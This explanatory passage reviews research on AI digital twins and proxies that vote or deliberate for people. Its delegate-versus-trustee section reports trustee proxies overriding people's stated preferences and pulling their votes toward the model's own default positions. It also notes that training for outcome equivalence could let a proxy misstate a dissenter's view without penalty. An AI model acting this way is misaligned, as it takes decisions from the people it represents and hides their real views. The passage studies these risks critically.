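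People's own inconsistency only partly explains the low correlations. Ahn and colleagues tested this with Twin-2K-500, in which participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. For each question, they measured how far each person's answer was from the average. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable across the two occasions, but the twins explained only about 5%. Most of the variation the twins missed therefore reflected stable differences between people.

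Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average human answer for everyone scored higher than the twins on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. A proxy can't use this method on a new draft, because nobody has voted on it yet. The comparison still shows that a twin can look accurate while using very little information about its person.

The evidence on political questions is mixed. On ten questions about policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of people's stable, question-specific differences from the average, compared with less than 1% on 29 questions on other topics. But in the 19 new studies, correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others. Both results come from the same pool of participants, so success on one set of policy questions doesn't guarantee success on another.

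### Why relevant answers matter most

The best guide to someone's answer is their earlier answer to the same question. In the analysis by Ahn and colleagues, it recovered 58% of the stable differences specific to that question, while twins without it recovered about 10%. Answers to similar questions can help too. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), 301 young smokers each rated ten messages about quitting on a five-point scale. Given a personal profile and seven of the person's ratings, the best models predicted the exact rating for 45% to 49% of the remaining messages, about 12 percentage points better than prompting without the past ratings.

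A more general record improves predictions less. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. The researchers gave models information from before 2023 and had them predict 500 people's later answers. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers. Background facts raised this to 50.7%, a written profile based on past answers to 52.1%, and retrieving the most relevant past answers to 53.1%. Together, this information added about five points, less than half the gain in the smokers' study. The tasks also differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that relevance matters more than quantity.

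In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing what interview material to give the model. They collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person. For the main comparison, they gave GPT-4.1 material from the older interviews of 100 of these people and had it answer questions from their most recent ones. Other language models then judged how closely its answers matched the person's real answers. With GPT-4o as judge, ten past answers chosen for relevance gave a closer match than 100 chosen at random (3.46 against 3.38 out of 5).

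Long records did more to reduce factual contradictions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, about 20% of the answers contradicted known facts about the person when the model had only a short Wikipedia profile. This fell to 14.9% with 100 relevant past answers and to 12.4% with 1,000 past answers in chronological order. Retrieval picks out what someone has said about the subject, but it can miss a relevant fact from another conversation. A proxy could combine both methods by always including a core record of its person and retrieving other material as needed.

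These results may not carry over to private citizens, because the model already had a lot of information about the people in the study that it would not have about a private citizen. Given only a person's name, it correctly answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about their interviews, compared with 89.3% when it had 1,000 past answers.

The best correlations come from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built twins of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. The study tested three freely downloadable models on 183 held-back questions and varied how many of 728 other answers the models received. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in the 19 studies. With no personal information, one model still reached 65% to 66% accuracy.

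Giving the models more of a person's past answers helped, though gains were small after the first three-quarters. The extra answers helped most on questions where people's real responses differed from what the model would guess without them. Letting models reason before answering improved correlation for two of the three models but hardly affected accuracy. Choosing past answers at random worked as well as choosing those on which people differed most, but the researchers did not test choosing by relevance.

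The main limitation for a political proxy is that only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Far more dealt with migration, housing and work, where one fact often implies another. Predicting whether someone rents their home is easier than predicting how they would rank three drafts on the voting age.

Another choice is whether to store someone's exact answers or a summary, which is cheaper to use. The evidence is mixed, as *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points out. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, summarising the interviews lowered the match by less than a point, and Peng and colleagues also found little difference. But in the German study, exact answers improved accuracy by an average of six to seven points for two of the three models and by less than one point for the third.

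Kinzinger and Hartmann give an example of a summary losing detail. On a six-point scale, a woman had chosen the lowest point for whether she reacts with annoyance when others take attention away from her. The summary said only that she "does not react annoyed", which could equally describe someone who chose the second-lowest point. Rankings often depend on such details, as they did when an incomplete note misled Callum's proxy.

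### When fine-tuning helps

In the revised study by Park and colleagues, a fairly small open model scored highest after being fine-tuned on participants' answers. Given their interviews and survey data, it matched 75.2% of answers, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning. Given only demographics, the fine-tuned model matched 62.2%. Fine-tuning helped the model use detailed personal information but did not make up for the lack of it.

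Ahn and colleagues found the opposite in both fine-tuned models they examined. In one, the typical spread of answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less than half as much of people's question-specific views as it had before fine-tuning. Training had made its predictions more like the swapped set in the residents' table. A developer who checked only whether the proxies had become more varied would have considered the training a success.

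One possible explanation is that the small model learned from answers to the same kinds of questions it was later tested on, while the model with the wider spread had to apply old survey answers to new studies. Fine-tuning can also teach style better than content. Li and colleagues found that it captured how public figures talk but led to more factual errors than prompting did. This is dangerous in a proxy, since people may trust a text more when it sounds like them. Jarrett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write opinions and criticisms for absent participants, therefore needed to test more than style.

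### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

The study by Gudino and colleagues tested choices closer to those a political proxy would make. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from short profiles including age, education, location and political leaning.

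The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, and several others predicted around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also compared the models with a simple party-line rule, which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the party-line rule can't make a prediction.

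The result shows that a model can learn more than party loyalty. In the main test, however, the model was given none of the participant's own choices, so it made very good guesses based on demographics, and two people with the same profile would get the same prediction. Some models were also unreliable, since reversing the order of the two policies changed their prediction more than 30% of the time.

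The study also aimed to estimate the whole group's preferences from a small sample. The choices of just 5% of the 267 participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were across the whole group. Adding predicted choices for some of the people outside the sample raised this to about 75%. The improvement was even larger when the models could use some of a person's own choices to predict the rest. But as with the swapped residents, a better estimate for the group does not show that the prediction for any one person is right.

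The lead researcher has since extended the approach from citizens to politicians. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) builds twins of Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records and combines them into twins of whole parties. It aims to test whether statements produced this way cover more of the views within a party than its official communications do. A party's twin is harder to check than a citizen's because it can't be compared with one person's answers.

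### Whose proxies are least accurate

In Brazil, all six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and predicted college-educated people's choices better than those of people without a college education. Gudino and colleagues trained the models on equal numbers from each group for this comparison, so the makeup of their sample does not explain the gap. Peng and colleagues also found lower accuracy for people with less education, people with lower incomes, and people at either political extreme. The two studies differ on centrists, who were among the easier people to predict in Peng and colleagues' American sample.

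If proxies voted in a real decision, these gaps would reduce some people's influence, just as errors in a mediator's reward model can. Many of them already have less political influence than others. They might also gain the most from a proxy, if long working hours keep them away from meetings.

Richer information can narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, demographic twins were 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted education group than for the worst. Adding interviews and survey answers cut this gap to 2.7 points. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points. Those groups differed by about as much in how consistently they answered on retest, so some of the remaining gap may reflect less stable answers rather than a worse proxy. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

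Comparing demographic groups can also miss the people a proxy serves worst. In the Dutch study, Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across gender, age and household type, but much lower accuracy for people with unusual combinations of answers. Someone who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote but supports letting prisoners vote could belong to a well-predicted group and still have a poor proxy. A proxy service could look for such cases by holding back some of each user's answers, predicting them, and showing the user how often the proxy was wrong.

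## What counts as representing a person faithfully

Predictive accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but only some errors change a group's decision. Callum lost the compromise because his proxy swapped two drafts, while a similar swap by Marek's proxy would have been harmless. Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge a proxy by the group's result. They consider a proxy good if the result is worth the same to the participants as it would have been with the person taking part, a standard called *outcome equivalence*. A proxy can meet this standard while misstating its person's views, and the standard doesn't specify which of those views the proxy should follow.

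### The parts of the definition

The definition breaks a discussion into parts, shown here with Joan as the participant.

| Part | Symbol | In the voting-age discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | $\theta_i$ | What Joan thinks of each possible group statement |
| State | $x$ | The question, and later the current draft |
| Utterance | $u_i$ | Joan's opinion, and later her criticism |
| Behaviour | $\pi_i$ | How likely Joan is to write any given text in a given state |
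| Mechanism | $\tau$ | The mediator, which turns everyone's texts into the next draft |
| Outcome | $\omega$ | The final group statement |
| Payoff | $g_i(\omega, \theta_i)$ | How much that statement is worth to Joan |

As in the Habermas Machine, a draft is written from participants' opinions and then revised in response to their criticisms. The revised draft is the outcome, and each participant's payoff from it depends on their own preferences.

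Joan might word her criticism differently on another day, and the mediator might turn the same criticisms into a different draft. The comparison therefore uses the *expected* payoff, which is the average over all the ways the discussion could go. To test Joan's proxy, a researcher replaces her with it, keeps the other four people and the mediator the same, and checks whether the expected payoffs change.

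### Copying, step matching and outcome equivalence

Jarrett and colleagues compare this standard with two stricter ones:

- *Copying*: in every state, the proxy is exactly as likely as Joan to write any given text.
- *Step matching*: the proxy may behave differently, but each step must have the same expected value as it would with Joan, whatever method someone uses to value the position the discussion has reached.
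- *Outcome equivalence*: only the expected payoffs at the end have to match.

A perfect copy passes all of these tests, and a proxy that passes step matching is also outcome equivalent. The reverse does not hold. Suppose Joan would have written that "later" could mean never, and her proxy writes that the review needs a date. The proxy has not copied her, but the outcome is the same if the mediator would add the same date in response to either comment.

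Step matching can be as demanding as copying, although it looks like a reasonable middle course. "Whatever method" includes arbitrary ones, such as awarding a point to any criticism that contains the word "never". Jarrett and colleagues prove that only an exact copy passes if every method and every conceivable mechanism counts.

They call copying "too strong" a test because it penalises differences that don't matter. A test could ask the proxy to match only the relevant part of each utterance, roughly its content rather than its style, but nobody knows in advance how to separate the relevant from the irrelevant. Outcome equivalence doesn't require that separation, because it ignores any difference that has no effect on the final payoffs.

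They also call copying "too weak". This objection applies only to imperfect copies, since a perfect copy passes every test, but imperfect copies are the only kind anyone can build. A score for how closely each of the proxy's texts resembles Joan's does not show how errors build up. A proxy with a 90% chance of getting each step right would get through five steps without a mistake only 59% of the time, and an early mistake can alter the draft that everyone else responds to.

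Their measure of a proxy's quality is

$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T},\; Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how everyone would really behave, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the same with the proxy in Joan's place, and $f(\pi,\tau)$ gives the probability of each outcome under mechanism $\tau$ when people behave as in $\pi$. $Q$ assigns every participant a payoff for each outcome, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two sets of expected payoffs. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and zero means replacing Joan did not change anyone's expected payoff.

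The "max" means that the score is the worst result over a family of mechanisms, $\mathcal{T}$, and a family of payoff functions, $\mathcal{Q}$, so the choice of families determines how strict the test is. With a single payoff function, a proxy could replace a statement that Joan certainly rates 4 out of 7 with a coin toss between one she rates 1 and one she rates 7, and still score a perfect zero if nobody else's expected payoff changed. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every payoff function, the proxy has to produce each outcome exactly as often as Joan would to score zero.

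The definition only partly accounts for changes of mind. Joan's behaviour can depend on the draft in front of her, so a faithful proxy must react to Marek's worry about schools as she would have. But her preferences, $\theta_i$, stay fixed. If the discussion would have changed what Joan wants, the definition gives no rule for whether to score the result by her old preferences or her new ones.

### The test on critiques

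Jarrett and colleagues used records from the Habermas Machine project to test whether language models could meet the standard. The data covered 2,290 people in 1,662 discussions, and in each discussion a group of three to five people considered one question. The researchers set aside 330 discussions for testing, so that no person or question in the test had appeared in training.

The proxies replaced people only at the critique step. Each proxy received the question, the draft statement, the person's opinion on the question, and the opinions and critiques the person had written on other questions in the same session. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to predict the critique the person actually wrote. Past opinions and critiques helped much more than a demographic profile, and adding the profile to them made almost no difference.

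One example concerns a wealth tax, which the participant supported with a reservation.

| Who wrote the critique | What it said |
|---|---|
| The participant | Agrees with a tax, but if it is too severe, wealthy people will leave |
| 1B model, not fine-tuned | Cannot see why the government wants the change; mentions £45 billion in revenue |
| 1B model, fine-tuned | Agrees, and thinks the statement captures the nuances well |
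| 30B model, not fine-tuned | Is unsure why the tax is needed; would rather help people on low incomes find jobs |
| 30B model, fine-tuned | Agrees, but the tax should not be so severe that people leave the country |

Only the fine-tuned 30B model included the reservation. However, the participant introduced it with "as I said earlier", so it was probably already in the opinion the proxy had received, and repeating an objection is easier than predicting a new objection to a draft.

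On the test set, fine-tuning made the models assign higher probabilities to people's real critiques. The researchers also had PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, compare each proxy's critique with the person's own. Fine-tuning and greater size both raised the proxies' scores, and the fine-tuned 30B model scored nearly as high as the real critiques.

To test outcomes, the researchers then gave the mediator a proxy's critique in place of one member's, or proxies' critiques in place of everyone's, and compared the revised statement with the one based on the real critiques. Models without fine-tuning clearly lowered the expected payoffs of the people they replaced, while fine-tuned models lowered them little or not at all.

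No person judged any of these results. The payoffs came from a personalised reward model like the Habermas Machine's, and PaLM 2 made the other comparisons. If the reward model is inaccurate for people who write like Marek, a bad proxy for him could get a good score. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest reason to call something a representative is that the people it represents endorse it, and they call for tests with humans.

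The experiment was also a less demanding test than the definition requires. The formula takes the worst case over many mechanisms and payoff functions, but the researchers used one mediator and one reward model and reported averages. Each person had also written an opinion on the question minutes earlier, whereas a proxy for Callum, who is at work and has not written anything about the current proposal, would have much less to work from. Jarrett and colleagues intend their proxies for simulations that help designers improve a procedure before real people use it, and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in actual decisions.

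### When any proxy would pass

Outcome equivalence can give a perfect score to a proxy that votes the opposite way from the person it represents. For example, if Ruth and Dev vote to lower the voting age and Joan votes against, the proposal passes by two to one. If Joan's proxy votes in favour instead, the proposal still passes, by three to none. The outcome is the same, so everyone's payoff is the same, and the proxy gets a perfect score, as would one that tossed a coin.

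A proxy's vote affects the result only if the other votes are split. With two other voters who each independently support the proposal with probability $p$, the chance of a split is

$$2p(1-p)$$

This probability is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 32% when $p$ is 0.8, and it falls quickly as the group grows. With 100 other voters, the chance of an exact tie is about 8% if each is equally likely to vote either way, and about 1% if each has a 60% chance of voting in favour. A coin-tossing proxy would agree with its person half the time, so it would change the result in about 4% of votes in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Outcome equivalence is therefore easier to satisfy in large groups, which are the groups for which people want proxies.

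If everyone sends a proxy, errors can also cancel out, as they did in the swapped predictions for the five residents.

Taking the worst case over several mechanisms can expose a bad proxy. Suppose the family includes a rule that a proposal passes only if everyone supports it:

| Rule | Joan votes against | Her proxy votes in favour | Does the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Passes, 2–1 | Passes, 3–0 | No |
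| Unanimity | Fails | Passes | Yes |

The proxy fails under unanimity, so it also fails the worst-case test. The "max" in the formula is essential because it catches a failure under any of the mechanisms tested, which a study that uses only one mechanism could miss.

The problem also arose in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment. When they replaced one member's critique, PaLM 2 scored the proxies similarly, with the weakest only 13 percentage points below the maximum. When they replaced everyone's critiques, the weakest was 30 points below it. They attribute this to the mediator's tendency to disregard outlying critiques. If the mediator ignores Joan's criticism because nobody else shares it, her proxy could write almost anything else that the mediator would ignore, and the final statement would be the same.

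This can be true even though Tessler and colleagues found that minorities gained weight in the group statement after the critique round. Minorities can include two people out of five, so an average for them may not show what happens to someone who is alone. The outlying critiques may also have been irrelevant text from models without fine-tuning, and a good mediator should ignore such text. Jarrett and colleagues observed the tendency but didn't measure how it affects real dissenters.

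They trained their proxies to imitate people's critiques and suggest that later work could train directly for outcome equivalence. That would be risky for dissenters. When the mediator's output doesn't depend on a critique, the proxy gets the same score whatever it writes, so training wouldn't teach it to state the dissent accurately. Imitation at least rewards the proxy for writing what Joan would have written.

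A misstated vote or critique matters even if it doesn't change the decision. A council may treat a unanimous result as a stronger mandate than a vote of two to one. Joan's neighbours may think she has changed sides. In a longer discussion, her objection might have persuaded someone, that evening or at the next meeting.

One solution is to count the record as part of the outcome, so that a two-to-one vote and a three-to-none vote are different results with different payoffs. Joan's proxy would then fail the test, but the test would also come closer to requiring a proxy to copy its person, because every recorded word might matter. A simpler approach is to use two tests, one for whether the proxy changes the group's decision and another for whether the person it represents accepts what it said on their behalf.

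The second test should cover reasons as well as votes. In the online study *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants compared an adviser that matched both the decision their values favoured and the reasons for it with one that matched only the decision and one that matched only the reasons. A proxy for Marek could likewise match his decision but not his reasons. It might vote against votes at 16 on the grounds that teenagers are immature, when his real objection is that schools teach too little about government. The group could meet that objection by adding civics lessons, but would not learn this from the proxy's argument.

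Even an accurate proxy may not give people everything they get from taking part. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves than when a proxy spoke for them. Their judgements of how accurately the proxy had represented them explained virtually none of the difference, and some participants described a loss of agency.

### When an unfaithful proxy gets a better result

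Outcome equivalence requires the same result, not one that is at least as good. A model by Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, shows why that matters. In their model, a proxy's expected position is a weighted average of its person's preference and the AI's prior, meaning its starting assumption about what people in general want:

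$$E[\theta'_m] = \lambda\,\theta_m + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_G$$

Here $\theta_m$ is person $m$'s preference, $\mu_G$ is the AI's prior, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more information. The group's decision is the average of the proxies' positions.

Say Joan and Ruth have to decide how many hours of civics lessons a school should give each month. Joan wants 3, Ruth wants 9 and the AI's prior is 4. Their proxies have enough information about them for $\lambda$ to be 0.5.

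| | Joan's side asks for | Ruth's side asks for | Decision | Distance from Joan's wish | Distance from Ruth's wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| By proxy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Joan does better by proxy, although her own proxy asks for more than she wants, because the AI's prior is close to her view and shifts Ruth's proxy much further than hers. Chen and colleagues measure each person's loss as the squared distance between the decision and their wish. By this measure, the total loss rises from 18 to 20. Proxies can never reduce the total, because direct participation produces the average of people's true wishes, which minimises it.

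This arrangement would pass a test of Joan's proxy that checked only whether she did at least as well. It rightly fails outcome equivalence, because Joan's gain makes Ruth worse off. A check on outcomes should therefore cover everyone in the group, not just the people who use proxies.

The model also includes the effort of telling a proxy what one thinks. People whose preferences lie on opposite sides of the prior reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from their own preference. When people are on the same side, each can rely on the other to make the effort. If taking part in person is burdensome enough, the group may be better off overall with proxies, even though the decision is worse. The model has only two people and one-dimensional preferences, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not how common it is.

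### Delegates and trustees

All these tests need a payoff, which has to be based on some account of what is good for the person. If the payoff is Joan's agreement with the final statement, the best proxy follows her views, but if it is her long-term welfare, the best proxy might sometimes vote against them.

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice for elected representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a *delegate* as someone who follows the expressed preferences of the people they represent, and a *trustee* as someone who follows their own understanding of the best course of action. It associates delegates most strongly with James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, and trustees with the politician Edmund Burke.

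A delegate suits people who want a proxy to express their own views. It respects their right to decide for themselves, and they can check it by comparing its vote with how they would have voted. If Joan opposes giving 16-year-olds the vote, her delegate votes against the change, even if the underlying model would otherwise vote for it.

But we still have to choose which evidence of a person's views a delegate should follow. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices. They had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. An AI given a person's 13 earlier choices matched 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an AI given the instructions. An AI given only two past choices did as well as one given the instructions.

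The difference seems to arise because people find it hard to describe their own preferences. Instructions written by an AI that had faced the same task worked about as well as the participants' choices. About half of the participants were better served by their choices and a quarter by their own instructions, with no difference for the rest. Participants were not significantly better than chance at picking the AI that served them better.

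Lottery choices are much simpler than political views, and someone's past votes may reflect party loyalty or a poor set of options. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a written instruction as a full account of what a person wants. A proxy service could ask Callum to rank a few sample drafts as well as describe his position.

A delegate's other weakness is that it cannot easily respond to anything new. Burke made this objection in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, when some people thought voters should be able to give members of parliament binding instructions. He asked what sort of reason it is "in which the determination precedes the discussion", and in which those who decide might be 300 miles from those who hear the arguments. He thought representatives owed voters their judgement as well as their work, and would betray them if they sacrificed that judgement to the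 voters' opinion.

This objection applies directly to Callum's proxy, which voted from last month's interview. A trustee could have taken Marek's argument into account.

But Burke's case for trustees supports AI trustees less than it may seem to. He wanted a representative to seek the good of the whole nation, not the private interests of Bristol, whereas an AI trustee for Joan would usually be expected to look after Joan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld with separating three questions: whether a representative aims at the good of all or of a part, whether they rely on their own judgement or someone else's, and how responsive they are to sanctions such as losing an election.

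Elected trustees have considerable freedom, but voters can remove them. An AI proxy has no such check unless its designers let people correct or withdraw it. Low and colleagues criticize earlier work on simulated representatives, including that of Jarrett and colleagues, on these grounds, because the people in those simulations cannot see, sanction or correct the systems representing them. This is a fair objection to using such proxies in real decisions, though Jarrett and colleagues warn against that use themselves.

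### What happens when a model acts as a trustee

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested the difference on 100 synthetic voters. GPT-4o invented their biographies, which covered a range of American incomes, occupations and political affiliations. Four language models voted on behalf of these characters on contested policies, such as immigration and universal healthcare, and on policies with broad expert agreement, such as vaccination and low tariffs.

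For the delegate votes, a model predicted how the character would vote. For the trustee votes, it estimated how well off the character would be if the policy passed and if it failed, on a scale from 0 to 100. A formula then combined the estimates, and the trustee voted yes if the total for yes was higher.

One version divided the next 30 years into six periods of five years:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

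Here $u_t$ is the character's estimated welfare in period $t$. If $\alpha$ is 1, all six periods count equally. If it is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and the first five years make up just over half the total weight. A higher $\alpha$ therefore gives the long term more weight.

The other version used one short-term estimate and one long-term estimate:

$$U(\alpha) = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

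Here $\alpha$ works in the opposite direction. If it is 1, only the short term counts, so a *low* $\alpha$ favours the long term.

For example, the models predicted that two of the characters, Margaret and Maria, would vote no because of their Republican values. Margaret is in poor health and supports her family, and Maria cares for elderly parents.

| Character and policy | If it passes: short, long term | If it fails: short, long term | Delegate | Trustee |
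|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret, a pension for everyone over 65 | 85, 90 | 50, 40 | No | Yes at any $\alpha$ |
| Maria, universal healthcare | 55, 70 | 75, 50 | No | Yes if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 |

Maria's vote depends on $\alpha$, which someone has to choose for her. Even though nothing about Maria changes, the totals are 61 for yes and 65 for no at $\alpha = 0.6$, and 64 for yes and 60 for no at $\alpha = 0.4$.

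Fulay and colleagues measured the models' own leanings by asking each model for its view without giving it a voter's biography, and called this view the model's default. On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the default much more often than delegates did.

| Model | Delegate's agreement with the default | Long-term trustee's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
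| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The defaults mostly leaned liberal, so conservative characters' positions shifted the most. For Republicans, agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19% among delegates to almost 62% among trustees. It rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Characters with incomes below $50,000 also shifted far more than those with incomes above $100,000.

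The trustees also removed much of the disagreement among the characters. GPT-4o supported universal healthcare on behalf of 65% of the characters when it acted as their delegate, but on behalf of essentially all of them when it acted as their trustee. A group of such trustees would have little disagreement about universal healthcare to deliberate over.

On policies where experts agree, three of the four models gave answers closer to the experts' view when acting as trustees. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, partly because its answers depended on the wording. As a trustee, it supported universal healthcare for every character, but it also supported the opposite statement in about 42% of cases.

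The closer agreement with experts is the main evidence in favour of trustees, but it is weaker than it looks because the models' defaults almost always matched the expert view on these policies. A trustee that reasoned well from the evidence and one that fell back on its default would therefore have moved in the same direction. To tell them apart, researchers would need policies on which a model's default is wrong and the experts are right.

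The characters are invented, so nobody can check how they would really vote. Language models tend to stereotype, as Peng and colleagues found with twins of real people, so the Republican delegates may have been too partisan. A real Margaret, with poor health and a family to support, might well want the pension. Part of the jump from 19% to 62% among Republicans could come from correcting a stereotype. The study shows that the choice of role strongly affects the vote, but it doesn't show which role represents people better.

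### The cost of each role

The trustees counted money, relationships, health and work as welfare, but gave little weight to principle. Margaret believes in self-reliance, so her delegate predicted that she would oppose the pension. Her trustee overrode that belief because she could use the money. People often vote against their own material interests because they think something is right, and a proxy that treats this as a mistake is wrong about them.

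For some decisions, welfare gives hardly any guidance. Lowering the voting age would barely affect Joan's health or finances over the next 30 years. A trustee estimating her welfare would have little basis beyond the model's existing leanings on votes at 16.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. With a trustee proxy, the company that trains the model decides much of this by default. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of such proxies could concentrate power in a few model providers.

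Delegates also have a drawback, which is greatest when the person they represent has the facts wrong. Dev might support a policy only because he wrongly believes that most European countries already have it. A delegate would repeat the error and vote accordingly. A proxy could instead tell Dev what it has found and ask whether he still supports the policy. He might change his mind or turn out to have other reasons, but the proxy would not be acting as a trustee, because Dev would still make the decision.

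This fits the view of Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is the usual starting point for the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin thought both sides were right. Representatives must act in people's interests and use some of their own judgement, but the people must still be able to judge for themselves and must not end up objecting to what representatives do in their name. Their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant".

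This suggests that a proxy should follow its person's stated views on what matters to them and use its own judgement only to apply those views to something new, such as a draft written after the interview. The proxy would then report what it did and why, so that the person could object. When its judgement conflicts with the person's stated view, it should follow the stated view until the person says otherwise. Errors from following stated views are easier for the person to recognise, and they don't push everyone's proxy toward the same default.

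Another possible target is the view the person would hold after hearing the discussion. Fulay and colleagues mention a related 2004 suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI could follow the values people would have if they knew more and had more time to think. Similarly, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge notes that elected politicians sometimes act on what they expect voters to want at the next election instead of what they promised at the last one.

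This target comes closest to what Callum would have contributed in person. A proxy that follows it respects his judgement more than a trustee does, because it tries to predict what he would conclude rather than decide what is good for him. But a proxy that votes for draft B because "Callum would have come round to it" may be predicting Callum correctly or may be presenting the model's opinion as his, and we can't tell which from his earlier statements. A politician who guesses wrong finds out at the election, but a proxy's guess can be checked only if Callum, or people like him, hear the arguments and say what they think.

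## What happens when proxies deliberate with each other

A proxy can record its person's views accurately in an interview and still represent them badly once other proxies argue with it. It may concede too easily, or prevail only because it writes more than the others. In November 2026, Anthis and colleagues reported tests of the whole process, first with simulated people and then with 746 real people.

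### From interview to policy

The process has three steps:

1. A proxy interviews its person. It describes the topic, asks what the policy should be and follows up with two more questions.
2. Five proxies discuss the topic in writing, under aliases. Each sends one message per round, because speaking time in human groups often depends on status and gender.
3. After each round, a separate AI system called the Policy Writer drafts a policy from what the proxies have said. The proxies respond to that draft in the next round.

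The proxies' instructions put them between a strict delegate and a proxy that predicts what its person would conclude. A proxy must not invent views for its person. It cannot accept or reject a proposal, though it can say its person might accept one. If the discussion disproves a reason the person gave, the proxy may argue for something else.

The first topic was rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. In 1,000 discussions, the proxies agreed so quickly that the Policy Writer ended every discussion at the first opportunity. The simulated people gave their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and 90% found the rule they most wanted in it. But they also gave another group's policy 3.97, and 69% found the rule they most wanted there too.

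Agreement was easy because a policy could contain up to ten rules, so adding one favourite rule did not mean dropping another. The proxies also kept arriving at the same ideas. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, while only 35 protected agents from being penalised for reporting problems.

Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to budgets. The proxies had to divide 100% of a fund among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another.

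### Measuring a proxy's influence

Each simulated person stated a preferred budget before the discussion. The researchers then measured how similar the group's final budget was to it:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |p_k - g_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the percentage the person wants for priority $k$, and $g_k$ is the percentage it gets in the group's final budget. Halving the sum avoids double-counting money that moves from one priority to another.

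One of the six topics was AI in education. Suppose Ruth's proxy takes part, with these invented results:

| Priority | Ruth wants | Group decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for all students | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Learning without AI | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Protecting students from harm | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Lessons about AI | 30% | 20% | 10 |

The differences add up to 50, so the similarity is 75. This means a quarter of the money would have to move to give Ruth exactly what she wants.

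A score of 75 doesn't show that her proxy succeeded, because a group that ignored everyone and split the money equally would score 80. The score is useful only in comparisons. In a version of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 75.0 between people and their own group's budget, and 68.8 between people and the budgets of other groups on the same topic. Having a proxy in the discussion therefore raised the average similarity by about six points.

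### What gave some proxies more influence

The main experiment covered 5,947 discussions. The researchers randomly varied the length of a proxy's messages, how cooperative and how analytical it was, whether it stated its person's percentages, when it spoke, and which language model it used.

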